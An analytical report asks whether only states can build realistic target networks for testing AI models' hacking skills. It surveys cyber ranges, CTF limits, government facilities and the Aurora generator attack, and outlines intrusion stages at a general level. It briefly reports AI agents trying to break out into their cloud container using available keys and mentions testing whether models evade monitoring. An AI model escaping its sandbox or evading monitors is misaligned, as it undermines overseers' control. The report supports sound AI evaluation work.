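# Whether only governments can build realistic target networks for AI intrusion testing

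## What makes a test network realistic

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people can try out attacks and defences. Governments and AI developers use ranges to test whether an AI system can break into an organisation's network and move through it. The target network is the part of the range that the AI system is told to attack. People disagree about who can build a good enough target network. Some argue that only states can build faithful copies of power grids, classified systems and foreign spies' methods, because only states know those things in detail. Others point to what companies and universities have already built.

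Governments and companies are both developing tests of AI models' hacking ability. In July 2026, US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking what frontier AI models can do in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. Private testers such as Irregular, Wiz and Vals AI were developing their own benchmarks. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that existing tests covered only the barest fundamentals and that the next ones would need environments resembling real production systems. Judging how closely a test environment resembles a real one requires a rough idea of what an intruder does.

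### The course of an intrusion

Most intrusions start with a foothold, an attacker's first access to a machine inside the network. An employee might open a malicious attachment, or a server on the internet might run software with a known flaw. The attacker then does reconnaissance to learn which machines respond, which accounts exist and where the interesting files are. This often turns up credentials, such as a password in a script or a login token in a machine's memory. Credentials allow lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. In most offices, much of this relies on Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions across an organisation's Windows machines, so an attacker who gains administrator rights there controls nearly everything. Finally, the attacker carries out the objective, which might be copying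 data out, encrypting it for ransom or, in a factory, changing how the pumps operate.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* sets out a method for scoring how hard such operations are and works through a ten-step scenario. The research organisation MITRE assembled the scenario from public reports about APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. A victim opens what looks like a harmless document, and the attacker collects whatever is within reach. If the victim seems worth more effort, the attacker brings in a program that is harder to detect, hidden inside an image, then raises its privileges and removes the first foothold. The attacker then installs two mechanisms for keeping access, steals credentials and uses them to start collecting again on a second machine.

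On Irregular's scale, a score below 4 means that a newcomer to security research could manage the task. The hardest single step of the APT29 scenario, lateral movement, scores 3.4, but the whole scenario scores 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. The formula guarantees part of that gap. It adds up the exponentials of the step scores, takes the logarithm, and then adds a fifth of a separate planning score, so a scenario can never score lower than its hardest step. The 5.4 therefore reflects a judgement that a chain of steps is harder than its individual steps, and is not evidence for it. That judgement is still plausible, and it is directly relevant to the kind of test that AI evaluators used first.

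### What a capture-the-flag task leaves out

A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a small security puzzle that the solver completes by recovering a hidden string from a vulnerable system. CTFs are convenient because a program can grade them by comparing two strings, and public puzzles have records of human players that serve as a ready-made baseline. However, solutions to the public puzzles also circulate online.

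In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, Ghanem (2025) described what these tasks miss. Nearly all the targets were Linux servers, whereas corporate networks run Windows and industrial equipment often runs real-time operating systems. The network was at best a handful of containers (lightweight packages of software that share one operating system), all visible to one another, so a quick scan revealed the whole layout. There were few false leads and hardly any monitoring. Success meant finding the string, whether or not the attacker could have taken data out of the network or caused any real-world effect.

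CTF challenges leave out most of a real intrusion. The solver still has to exploit a flaw, but reconnaissance is reduced to a scan, a flat network leaves almost no room for lateral movement, the objective is just a string, and there is no need to stay hidden. Ghanem thought the tedious parts were a particular loss. No CTF player wants to spend hours mapping a network, but testers could learn a good deal about how models behave by having them do it. The first thing he would want to check was probably whether a model could evade a monitoring system. He also acknowledged that these limitations were more habits of CTF design than necessary features, and that each could be fixed. AISI mostly chose to build from scratch instead.

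Another gap is what the solver knows in advance. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025), an account of an AI agent's performance in an industrial CTF run by the security company Dragos, points out that players know every puzzle has a solution. The puzzles also stay fixed while real opponents adapt, and a wrong answer has no consequences.

It is not obvious which way all this biases the results. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail to put the tasks in sequence or to recover from errors they caused themselves. Single-task tests therefore seem to overstate how dangerous these models are, though Irregular concludes that they understate the risk.

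A simpler problem with CTFs by 2026 was that the best models were passing them. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran a set of challenges, the harder of which almost no human participants had solved, even with help from 2025 chatbots. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview had a 73% success rate on expert-level CTFs, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. Scores this high make it hard to tell strong models apart, and testers have turned to ranges.

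### Ways to build a target

*Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges* (Hwang and Bush, 2015), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Department of Defense, places cyber ranges between pure computer simulation and experiments on live systems. Moving towards the live end generally makes tests more realistic but less repeatable. There are five main options along this spectrum.

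Software simulation is the most abstract kind of test network. A program models the machines and their traffic without running the real software. It is cheap, it can run thousands of times from the same starting state, and nothing can break. But it captures only the properties its developers chose to include, so an attacker cannot discover a flaw they left out. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in research on automated defence, some groups worked in abstract simulations and others on improvised testbeds, which made it hard to compare results or to move a trained system from one setting to another.

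The next option is a virtual machine, a complete computer, operating system included, that runs as a program on a larger one. The target can therefore contain real Windows with its real flaws. Ghanem said AISI used many virtual machines on dedicated servers because container tools handled other operating systems and realistic monitoring badly. The main cost is the skilled labour of configuring everything. Runs are easy to repeat because a saved copy returns every machine to its starting state. Safety depends on isolating the range, and that isolation also needs testing. Slater told Axios that his company's agents had tried to get out into the cloud container they were running on, using keys they had access to.

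Industrial control systems (ICS) are the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. To build a test version, builders can connect real controllers to a simulated process, a method called hardware in the loop. A controller might read the level of a simulated tank and send commands to a simulated valve. At worst, an accident ruins a controller. The simulated process resets at once, though someone may have to restore the hardware. *ICS-CTM2* (2022), a maturity model for industrial testbeds, rates such mixed set-ups as cheaper to develop and easier to scale than fully physical ones, at some loss of fidelity. But *Architecture and Security of SCADA Systems* (2020), a review of industrial supervision systems, marks hardware in the loop as not cost-efficient.

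A full physical replica uses real equipment throughout. Constantin (2026), in *The FBI built a fake town to train agents for cyberattacks*, describes an extreme case, the FBI's replica town in Alabama, which has houses, a hospital and a data centre. The SCADA review rates physical testbeds highest for fidelity but low on nearly everything else, because they are expensive, hard to reconfigure and scale, and their experiments are hard to repeat. Checking a result is also expensive for other researchers. *Towards Flexible Security Testing of OT Devices* (2020) notes that for one such testbed, they would have to buy a great deal of hardware. An attack on a replica can wreck equipment or hurt someone nearby, but no outside customer loses power or water.

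The last option is to attack a real product or a live system instead of a copy. A commercial product on the tester's own bench is fairly cheap, safe and easy to reset, but it is only one component of a network. A live network is complete but cannot be reset. Hwang and Bush rule out live systems when testers cannot count on access, when the collateral damage would be intolerable, or when the system is too complex to instrument. Industrial plants tend to meet the first two conditions. *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* (Conti, Donadel and Turrin, 2021) calls attacks on working plants difficult if not impossible, because they can damage the process, and adds that owners hesitate even to share data that might expose their weaknesses.

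Builders often mix these methods. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (Ani, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 41 papers on industrial testbeds and found that more than half combined methods, while 17% were purely physical and another 17% purely software.

### Six properties of realism

A target's realism depends on more than how it was built, so it is more useful to assess six properties separately. For example, a replica with real turbines may have nobody in its control room, while a cheap virtual network may reproduce a company's permissions exactly.

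- Layout: which machines can reach which others, through what firewalls, and which parts of the network trust each other. The standard reference design for industrial networks, the Purdue Model, puts a buffer zone between the office and the plant and sends all traffic through it. Conti and colleagues note that real sites rarely keep to this, so a textbook layout can be the less faithful one.
- Software and configuration: operating systems, versions, missing patches, accounts, permissions and security settings. Control systems can stay in service for decades, as Ani and colleagues point out, and insecure old machines run alongside modern ones.
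- Physical behaviour: whether pumps, breakers and sensors respond to commands as real ones would, and at the right speed. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) proposes a five-point scale for infrastructure ranges. A range with office computers only gets 1, some industrial protocols and basic simulation earn 3, and 5 requires simulated physics or hardware in the loop, together with authentic logs and traffic.
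- Users and accumulated clutter: people who log in, send mail and open attachments, and the forgotten accounts, stale files and half-retired servers that pile up over the years. Imitating people is expensive. Hwang and Bush observe that recorded traffic looks real but cannot respond to live input, while generators that model realistic behaviour need a great deal of expert work.
- Defenders: monitoring tools, and the security operations centre (SOC), the people and tools that watch a network and respond to intrusions. Sperisen and colleagues want active defenders in future tests but warn that they make a test much more complex and expensive, and that the outcome then depends on how skilled those defenders are.
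- Attacker's methods: whether the test reflects the tradecraft of the intruders people fear, meaning the methods, tools and habits by which a particular attacker works and avoids detection. The builders decide much of this when they fix the starting point, the objective, the time limit and the penalty for making noise.

The attacker's methods are part of what makes a test network realistic. Hwang and Bush argue that a system's security depends on who is attacking it, so a tester has to specify the adversary before a security measurement means much. A criminal gang may rely on stolen passwords, while a state service may hold a zero-day, a software vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. MITRE's APT29 scenario is based on public reports, so it cannot include methods that nobody has made public.

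### Fidelity and external validity

Fidelity is how closely a test network matches the system it represents in a stated respect. "High fidelity" alone is ambiguous because it could refer to any of the six properties. Higher fidelity is not always worth the expense. Hwang and Bush recommend "tunable fidelity", which means adding detail only where the scenario needs it. External validity is how far a result on the test network holds for real networks. It depends on the claim being made as well as on the test network.

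Zero Energy, a range that AISI built to represent the network of a fictional research company, was fairly realistic in its security architecture but not in its users and defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate Active Directory forests (independent sets of accounts and permissions), a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on the machines, much as a carefully run company might have. The builders did not plant an attack path, meaning a deliberate route to the objective. The range also had no SOC, no real users and no legacy clutter. Two OpenAI models took control of it, which is good evidence that they could find their own way past technical controls of this kind, but no evidence that they could have done so with a competent SOC monitoring the network.

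The missing properties can bias the result in different directions. A network without defenders is easier to attack, but one without clutter may be harder, because forgotten accounts and unpatched servers are often how intruders get in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Failures also need careful interpretation. When Claude Mythos Preview could not finish an industrial range, AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the office-computer part, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

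Builders could reduce the guesswork by comparing their networks with real ones. Ani and colleagues distinguish verification, checking whether a testbed meets its designers' specification, from validation, checking whether it represents the real system well enough for the intended use. Of the 41 papers in their review, 23 mentioned no evaluation of either kind, and only one compared its testbed with a real industrial control system.

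## The argument that only states have the necessary knowledge

To check a test network against a real one, someone has to be able to see the real one, and for some networks hardly anyone can. An electricity company will not show a stranger the plans of its substations, and an intelligence agency is even less likely to show its own network. This is the root of the argument that realistic targets are a job for governments. In full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

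1. A realistic target network requires certain facts about the system it represents, such as its layout, equipment and settings, and the methods of its likely attackers.
2. For the networks that matter most, only states hold those facts.
3. States cannot share them with outside builders.
4. So only states can build realistic targets for those networks.

The conclusion follows from the premises, unless an outsider happens to guess right, but the premises are strong assumptions. A tester who wants to know whether a model can attack water plants in general may not need the drawings of any particular plant. A state may also know more about a subject than anyone else without being the only one that knows it. And officials who pass a secret to vetted contractors have shared it outside the government, even if the public never hears of it.

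### Who has argued something like this

The best-known statement of this argument is about assessing AI models. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Rishi Sunak (2023) announced what became AISI and said that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He gave this as one reason not to let AI companies assess their own models, and added that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe. This does not imply that a government has to build its own test networks, since it could assess a risk on a network that a contractor built.

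OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for US federal law, comes closer to the full argument. It says the federal government has capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including access to classified intelligence, expertise in cyber defence and secure computing environments. This is nearly the second premise, but OpenAI doesn't draw the conclusion. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, to certify outside assessors, and it rejects "a single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI also asks national security agencies to provide staff and cyber threat data to CAISI immediately. Presumably CAISI did not already have everything it needed, so knowledge is divided within the government too.

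Other developers have made similar but vaguer claims. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told the US government that the government had unique expertise and intelligence on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "and related national security issues". Those issues may include cyberattacks, since the Forum works on them, but the Forum didn't name them there. It asked for testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories and for closer collaboration between government and industry. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the relevant expertise as "uniquely held" by CAISI, AISI and the agencies they work with. Microsoft concludes from this that companies and governments have to do the testing together.

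*A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, claims that the national laboratories' supercomputers can model nuclear reactions, energy systems and weapons effects at a scale nobody else can match. That computing power is a real advantage, but most target networks need little of it, since simulating something like the water level in a tank does not take a supercomputer.

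Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that private evaluators design the benchmarks and run the tests, while government agencies choose the risks to examine and interpret the findings. It credits the agencies with "interpretive authority that no outside evaluator can replicate". Scale sells evaluations, so this division of labour suits it. The company describes its existing work with CAISI the same way, saying that it builds the benchmarks and the government provides subject experts.

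Most of these statements amount to the claim that states are best placed to judge the results, and some add that states know things nobody else does. None claims that only a state can build the target, so that stronger claim has to rest on its premises.

### Infrastructure

The second premise, that only states hold the necessary secrets, is weakest for infrastructure. The company that runs a power station has the drawings, because its engineers or contractors made them and its staff need them for repairs. In the United States, private companies own much of the electricity grid, and towns and cities own many of the water utilities. A municipal water department is legally part of the state, but people who make this argument are unlikely to have one in mind.

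Regulators hold copies of some of this material. For energy, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) sets out how the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission must handle it. The protected category includes specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information that could help someone plan an attack, but not a facility's general location. The public cannot get the protected information through a freedom-of-information request. A designation lasts up to five years, and officials can renew it. Even after it lapses, the Commission keeps the material non-public until an official decides otherwise.

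There are several ways to get access, though:

- Owners can ask the Commission's staff directly for information about their own facilities, though not for most of what the Commission itself produced.
- An outside agent can do the same with the owner's written authorisation, so a private firm working for a utility could obtain the material.
- Federal employees can get it for their work if they sign an agreement to protect it.
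- Anyone else has to explain in writing why they need the information, whether other information would do and how long they need it for, and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In that last case, an official called the CEII Coordinator weighs the applicant's need against the sensitivity of the material. A rejected applicant can appeal. The Commission can also share information on its own initiative with grid owners, regional bodies and the centres through which companies exchange warnings. These details come from the 2020 edition. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Delegations to the Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII) Coordinator*, part of a title last amended in July 2026, still assigns the Coordinator to review requests under the same section.

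So the third premise is false for this kind of information, because the state can share it and has a procedure for doing so. The restrictions are a bigger problem for publication. A researcher who signed a non-disclosure agreement might be able to build a faithful network and test a model on it, but could hardly release the network for others to check.

The rule also covers only information that companies file with the government or that the government produces, not the copy in the utility's own files. An owner could give a tester its drawings without involving the Commission, subject to its contracts and any other security rules that apply, but finding a willing owner is the harder part.

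Unlike any single owner, a government can collect filings from many companies, which may let it see how their systems depend on one another. That would help it build a copy of a whole region's grid, although university researchers have tried to avoid needing this information by using synthetic grid models. For a single plant, the owner probably knows more than the regulator.

### Classified systems

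The argument is much stronger for secret networks, because outsiders can't look up their layout and people who know it can go to prison for passing it on. The US legal term for such a network is "national security system", which covers information systems used for intelligence, for cryptology related to national security, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon (summarised in House Republican Policy Committee, 2026).

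However, the definition includes systems that others operate on the government's behalf. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on protecting national security systems, and the National Law Review (2026) notes that it also applies to contractors that run such systems for an agency. Some employees of private companies therefore know these networks firsthand, possibly better than most officials do. It would be more accurate to say that states control who has this knowledge. A contractor can build a faithful copy, but only if the agency wants one.

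The people who build a range also don't need to know the secrets themselves. SimSpace, a company that sells cyber ranges, offers to model US military command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. This is advertising, and it doesn't show that SimSpace's engineers have seen the nuclear command network. A military customer could buy the range and add the sensitive details itself.

A faithful copy of a secret network would presumably be secret too, so testers would have to use it inside a classified facility, but the state can bring the AI model there. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says that its agreements with AI developers support testing in classified environments and that evaluators from across government may take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with fewer safeguards or none. But a classified environment may just be a set of computers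 approved for secret material, so these agreements aren't evidence that anyone has copied a classified network.

Developers have also asked for access to what states know. Anthropic (2025) urged the US government to open classified channels between AI companies and intelligence agencies, speed up security clearances for industry staff, and develop national-security evaluations with developers. These requests make sense only if states can share at least some of their knowledge. For classified systems, the third premise is better read as a claim about what states choose to share. That may not help a private builder much, since an agency can refuse without giving a reason.

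### Tradecraft

Knowledge of attackers' methods is split between states and private firms, and each side sees things that the other misses.

Intelligence agencies can intercept an attacker's messages or break into the attacker's computers. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that the Netherlands' intelligence service had done this to APT29, the Russian group that MITRE's ten-step scenario imitates, and had watched through a security camera as people came and went. An agency in that position may see tools before anyone uses them, and break-ins that the victims never notice. In most countries, a private firm that did the same would be committing a crime.

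Incident-response firms, which organisations hire after a break-in, work mainly from what the intruder left behind, but they can still discover a lot. In December 2020 the security company FireEye uncovered the SolarWinds campaign, in which intruders had hidden a back door in software used by several US government departments. The US government later blamed the Russian service behind APT29. Private firms have also published details of attacks on industrial equipment, such as Triton, malicious software designed to interfere with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, which FireEye and Dragos each described in 2017.

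MITRE collects published findings like these in ATT&CK, a free catalogue of attackers' techniques and the groups known to use them. Range builders can also draw on what they learn from clients. SpecterOps (2026), a security company that sells ranges for AI testing, advertises that it does this.

The public record over-represents the intrusions that somebody caught. It also lags, because a firm must finish at least part of its investigation before publishing. A range built from public reports may therefore reflect older methods and less careful intruders. States share some of what they know, which narrows the gap. CSIS credits the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 with underpinning exchanges of threat information between US agencies and private companies, partly by protecting companies from liability. Agencies presumably withhold information that would reveal how they obtained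 it.

How much this gap matters depends on the question being asked. In an AI intrusion test, the model is the attacker and usually chooses its own methods, so the builders need to know more about defences than about the habits of foreign spies. Knowledge of secret tradecraft is important for judging whether the model would be useful to a particular foreign service, or whether it can do anything that service can't already do. Those judgements are mostly about interpreting the results, and the developers' claims about unique government knowledge are most convincing there.

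### What zero-days cost a private tester

Testers can buy some of the knowledge they need. A model may have read about published vulnerabilities in training, so a hard test may need unpublished ones. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* describes a July 2026 request to EquiStamp, a private evaluation company, for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished vulnerabilities.

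Chris Canal, EquiStamp's co-founder and chief executive, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about zero-days on the exploit market. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, twenty zero-days would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of building a network around them.

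The price of zero-days makes some tests too expensive for small evaluators, but it doesn't show that only states have the necessary knowledge. The market exists because people outside government find and sell vulnerabilities. A state has more money and may have its own stock of zero-days, but it also has a reason not to use them, because a test could reveal the flaw to the AI developer whose servers record the session.

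Writing new flaws into a copy of a real program is cheaper than buying vulnerabilities, although an invented flaw may differ from the mistakes programmers make by accident. Letting the model search for unknown flaws itself would also save the cost of buying them. According to Canal, one frontier AI company dismissed his concern on the grounds that its model could simply use the open internet as an "exploit finder". But if the model probed other people's systems in the process, the tester would need the owners' permission.

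### Three networks compared

A tester who wanted to copy a US town's water plant, a medium-sized company's office network and a US intelligence agency's internal network would need knowledge and authority from a different party for each.

| | Water plant | Company network | Intelligence agency's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the layout | The utility and the engineers who built the plant | The company's IT staff, often incompletely | The agency and its cleared contractors |
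| Who knows the equipment | The utility, and the manufacturers that sell it | The company and its software suppliers | The agency and its cleared contractors, even where the products are commercial |
| Who knows the attack methods | Industrial-security firms and intelligence agencies | Mostly incident-response firms | Intelligence agencies, with part of the picture public |
| Who can authorise an attack on the live system | The utility | The company, and its cloud providers for their parts | The agency, within the government's rules for such systems |

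A tester with a cooperative utility and enough money for the controllers could build a good copy of the water plant without classified information. The energy rule wouldn't normally apply, because its definition of sensitive design information covers only the production, transport and distribution of energy. A government could still contribute intelligence about which foreign groups are interested in water plants and what they have tried, which would help the tester choose a starting point and an objective.

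The state has almost no special knowledge of the company network. A government tester would have to ask the company for the layout, just as a private one would. The company may not be able to describe it fully, because forgotten accounts and half-retired servers are by nature undocumented.

An outsider would have to guess at nearly everything about the intelligence agency's network. Even another part of the government couldn't attack the live system on its own authority. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets out the role of the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) as National Manager for national security systems. According to the National Law Review, the director can issue emergency directives ordering agencies to protect those systems.

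Legal authority is mainly a problem for tests on live systems, since breaking into someone else's network without permission is a crime. A replica belongs to whoever built it, so the owner of the original doesn't have to approve each attack. The builder needs the owner's cooperation only to get details of the original network. The details of the agency's network are classified, so the builder needs the state's permission to have them.

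The full argument therefore works for only one of the three networks, and even there a contractor could do the building.

### The shortage of builders

Good copies of even ordinary company networks have been hard to find, which suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle. Ghanem said the ranges available when AISI looked were not quite right for testing frontier models. He said this was partly because the people with the skills to build realistic ranges were busy defending real networks, which he thought was probably a good thing. Companies often lack even a good staging copy of their own systems, a duplicate on which engineers can try out changes, because the engineers would rather spend their time making the real system more secure than keeping a copy up to date.

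Ghanem also thought that the existing ranges served other purposes. The biggest market was probably training people, and training ranges often demonstrate a single vulnerability and give the player little else to try. Some products from the early 2020s suited the reinforcement-learning models of that time, which learned by trial and error in much simpler settings. Tools that generate ranges automatically can combine stock vulnerabilities in many ways, but they have trouble producing a coherent network, where a PDF on one machine might reveal how another part of the network is arranged.

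Access to state secrets doesn't give a government people who can configure a convincing Windows network, and AISI, a government body, was short of builders too. While describing its technical set-up, Ghanem invited anyone in the audience with experience of building such things to talk to him afterwards.

One practitioner offered this explanation as a theory in early 2025. A government employee would be unlikely to discuss classified obstacles in a public talk. Still, his explanation fits company networks much better than secrecy does. The two explanations are compatible, since copying an intelligence agency's network would require scarce builders and secret facts.

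Private testers also have problems mostly unrelated to secrets. Some told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release, and that they often share a single access point with capped usage. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, said these limits arise because developers grant access voluntarily, so testers have to keep developers happy. A state could change this by law. OpenAI's proposal would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. This would give the state an advantage over private testers, but through legal power rather than knowledge of networks.

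### Confirming that a copy is accurate

These objections do not refute a weaker version of the argument, which is that only a state can confirm that a replica resembles a secret network. Suppose a private company builds its best guess at an intelligence agency's network from published security standards, job advertisements and the recollections of former officials. The guess might be excellent, but only someone with access to the original could tell, and the state decides who has access.

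This fallback claim applies only when the original system is secret. A utility can check a copy of its own water plant against the original, and a company can do the same with its own network. Even an agency that can compare its copy with the original could easily build a simplified network, call it realistic and never measure how far it differs from the real one.

The agency may also be unable to publish what it finds, because announcing that a public replica was accurate would reveal the layout of the secret network. The tests can be secret too. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House was moving ahead in August with a voluntary framework for testing models' cyber capabilities, while the standards behind the evaluations remained classified. If the details of the test networks also stay classified,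 outsiders will have to take the government's word for how realistic they are.

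## What governments have built

US agencies have described several of their test networks in public, at least in outline, and some have let AI systems attack or defend them. Most of these facilities predate the worry about AI intruders. Agencies wanted them to train soldiers and investigators, test weapons, or practise restarting a power grid. Contractors and universities did much of the work.

| Facility | What it reproduces | Who built or runs it | Main users | Known AI tests |
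|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Range Complex | Military and commercial networks | Lockheed Martin, for the Defense Department | Military testers, trainees and weapons programmes | None |
| Idaho National Laboratory's grid | Nothing, since it is a working grid | A Battelle-led contractor, for the Department of Energy | Agencies, utilities and manufacturers | None with an AI intruder |
| Plum Island exercises | Small utilities during a blackout | University of Illinois researchers and others, for DARPA | Research teams and utility staff | None with an AI intruder |
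| Kinetic Cyber Range | A small town | The FBI | Investigators from the FBI and other agencies | None |
| Oak Ridge's range | A large business network | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Government evaluators of security products | Defensive AI tools |
| CyberLayer | Office networks, in simulation | MITRE | MITRE's researchers | Language models as attackers |
| Control Environment Laboratory Resource | A water plant, a dam and other sites | Two national laboratories, for the US cyber defence agency CISA | Trainees and researchers | Claude as an attacker |

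### The National Cyber Range

The US military's main general-purpose cyber range began in 2008 as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lockheed Martin built it, and the Test Resource Management Center, the Defense Department office that oversees test facilities, took it over in 2012. It has since grown into several linked sites. According to the center's *National Cyber Range Complex*, the sites serve the department's testing, training, experimentation and acquisition staff. Their uses include rehearsing missions, improving offensive capabilities and testing defences.

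According to Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site*, one of these sites can emulate Defense Department networks, including degraded connections, simulated traffic and the certificate system used to verify the identity of users and machines. It also has radio equipment, hardware in the loop and separate rooms for highly secret programmes. The original range could handle work up to Top Secret and run four independent tests at once, each at a different classification level, according to the Test Resource Management Center's archived page *National Cyber Range*.

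A faithful copy of a classified network could exist in a place like this. The Defense Department has the original networks and could compare any copy with them, but it has not published such a comparison. No test of an AI intruder there is publicly known.

The National Cyber Range's contracts complicate the idea that only a state could have built it. According to HigherGov, a website that tracks US government contracts, the government awarded Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $108 million for work on the range. It did so without competition because it believed that only one company could provide the service. That may not mean Lockheed was irreplaceable, since officials can also use this justification when switching suppliers would waste a lot of time or money. But Lockheed's role continued after the original construction. In 2023 the army also chose the company to plan and run events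 at the Charleston site, as Lockheed Martin (2023) announced. Another company, SimSpace, also supplies the military with ranges.

### Aurora and the power grid

Idaho National Laboratory has a real power grid at its desert site, with high-voltage lines and substations, and staff can isolate part of it for experiments. In March 2007, engineers used this grid for the Aurora test, which the Department of Homeland Security sponsored. They connected a 27-ton diesel generator to the grid and attacked the generator through a protective relay, the device that is supposed to disconnect it when something goes wrong.

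The attack relied on timing. A generator connected to a grid turns in step with the grid's alternating current. When the relay opened the circuit breaker, the generator lost its load, sped up slightly and drifted out of step. The relay then closed the breaker, and the grid wrenched the heavy rotor back into step almost instantly. Each repetition twisted the shaft violently. The rubber coupling between the engine and the generator broke apart, throwing off pieces, and after about three minutes the machine was smoking and ruined. The engineers had paused the attack for much of that time to check the damage.

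Engineers already knew that reconnecting a generator out of step was dangerous, and they could have calculated the force on the shaft. But a simulated generator breaks only if somebody has written a rule for when it breaks. The real generator in the Aurora test showed which part gave way first, how the damage built up over several blows, and that nothing in this set-up intervened in time. The test also made it much harder for a utility to suppose that a cyberattack would at worst switch the power off until somebody switched it back on, since a wrecked generator can take months to replace.

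But the Aurora engineers started with control of the relay, so the experiment didn't measure how hard it would be to reach one from an office computer. They also tested only one generator, and many others have better protections. An AI intrusion test could likewise separate reaching the relay from damaging the generator. A virtual network can show whether a model reaches the relay, and Aurora has already shown what may happen next. Testers would not need to destroy a generator for every model, provided that somebody uses results like Aurora's to correct the simulation.

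DARPA tested both people and machines in exercises on Plum Island, a federally owned island off Long Island, as part of a programme on recovering from a cyberattack on the power grid. In the November 2018 scenario, the power had been out for weeks. Researchers and utility staff had to restart small utilities without outside electricity (a "black start") while a team of attackers kept interfering. University of Illinois researchers helped lead the building of the test grid, which had real substation equipment.

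The exercises had live defenders, tired operators and instruments that nobody could fully trust, all of which most AI test networks lack. They took place before language models could carry out attacks on their own. Repeating them for each new model would mean bringing dozens of specialists to an island for about a week.

### The FBI's town

The FBI's replica town in Huntsville, Alabama, is probably the most physically detailed of these facilities. Constantin reports that it covers 22,000 square feet and has 200 servers. Crown's *1,400 train at new Ala. FBI complex built as real-world town* also mentions a power company, a courthouse, a hotel, a petrol station and an arcade. More than 1,400 students have trained there since it opened in February 2025. They come from the FBI and partner agencies, according to 256 Today's *Inside the FBI’s Huntsville cyber town*.

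Most of this realism is for investigators. HSToday's *Inside the FBI’s Massive Kinetic Cyber Range in Huntsville* describes students taking apart a car's interior to extract its electronic control unit, which may hold evidence of where the car has been. The range needs real panels because investigators have to find the unit behind the right one. A language model attacking over a network would be affected by how the 200 servers were configured, what accounts they had and whether anybody was watching them, but not by the hotel furniture. The range might be useful for AI testing if those parts are realistic, but the FBI built it to teach people what to do at a scene.

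### Ranges that tested AI defenders

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built a range to evaluate security tools, particularly those that use machine learning. Around 2020 it hosted two competitions for the US government. In the first, tools for protecting individual computers were tested on 100,000 samples of malicious software. In the second, network-monitoring tools had to pick out attempted break-ins, some much stealthier than others, from the heavy traffic of a business network. The laboratory automated the experiments so that every tool faced the same conditions.

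The builders found it especially hard to avoid giving away the answers. If all the malicious files come from one server and all the harmless ones from another, a learning system can score perfectly by checking the sender, even if it can't recognise malicious software. Builders of AI intrusion tests have a similar problem when they plant an attack path. A model may find the one server with an odd name or a suspiciously recent password file because it looks like part of a test, a hint the model wouldn't have in a real network.

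*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (2026) describes FARLAND, an environment that MITRE and the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, developed for training software agents to defend networks. FARLAND can make the network gradually more complex and rearrange it between runs. It doesn't train attackers, so it is at most a sign that the NSA knows how to build environments for AI systems.

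CRATE, the cyber range of the Swedish defence research agency FOI, is a more open example. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes tests of automated defenders on it. FOI staff set up the network. The Swedish Defence Matériel Administration, which buys equipment for the armed forces, had created the original scenario, including the network's layout and ratings of how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its parts mattered. A defence ministry's range can evidently support published research, at least when the scenario can be released.

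### OCCULT

In spring 2024 MITRE began work on OCCULT, a framework for testing what language models can contribute to cyberattacks. MITRE is a private non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and it paid for OCCULT from its own research budget. OCCULT is therefore a borderline example of government work, but MITRE has published much more about it than agencies usually publish about their ranges.

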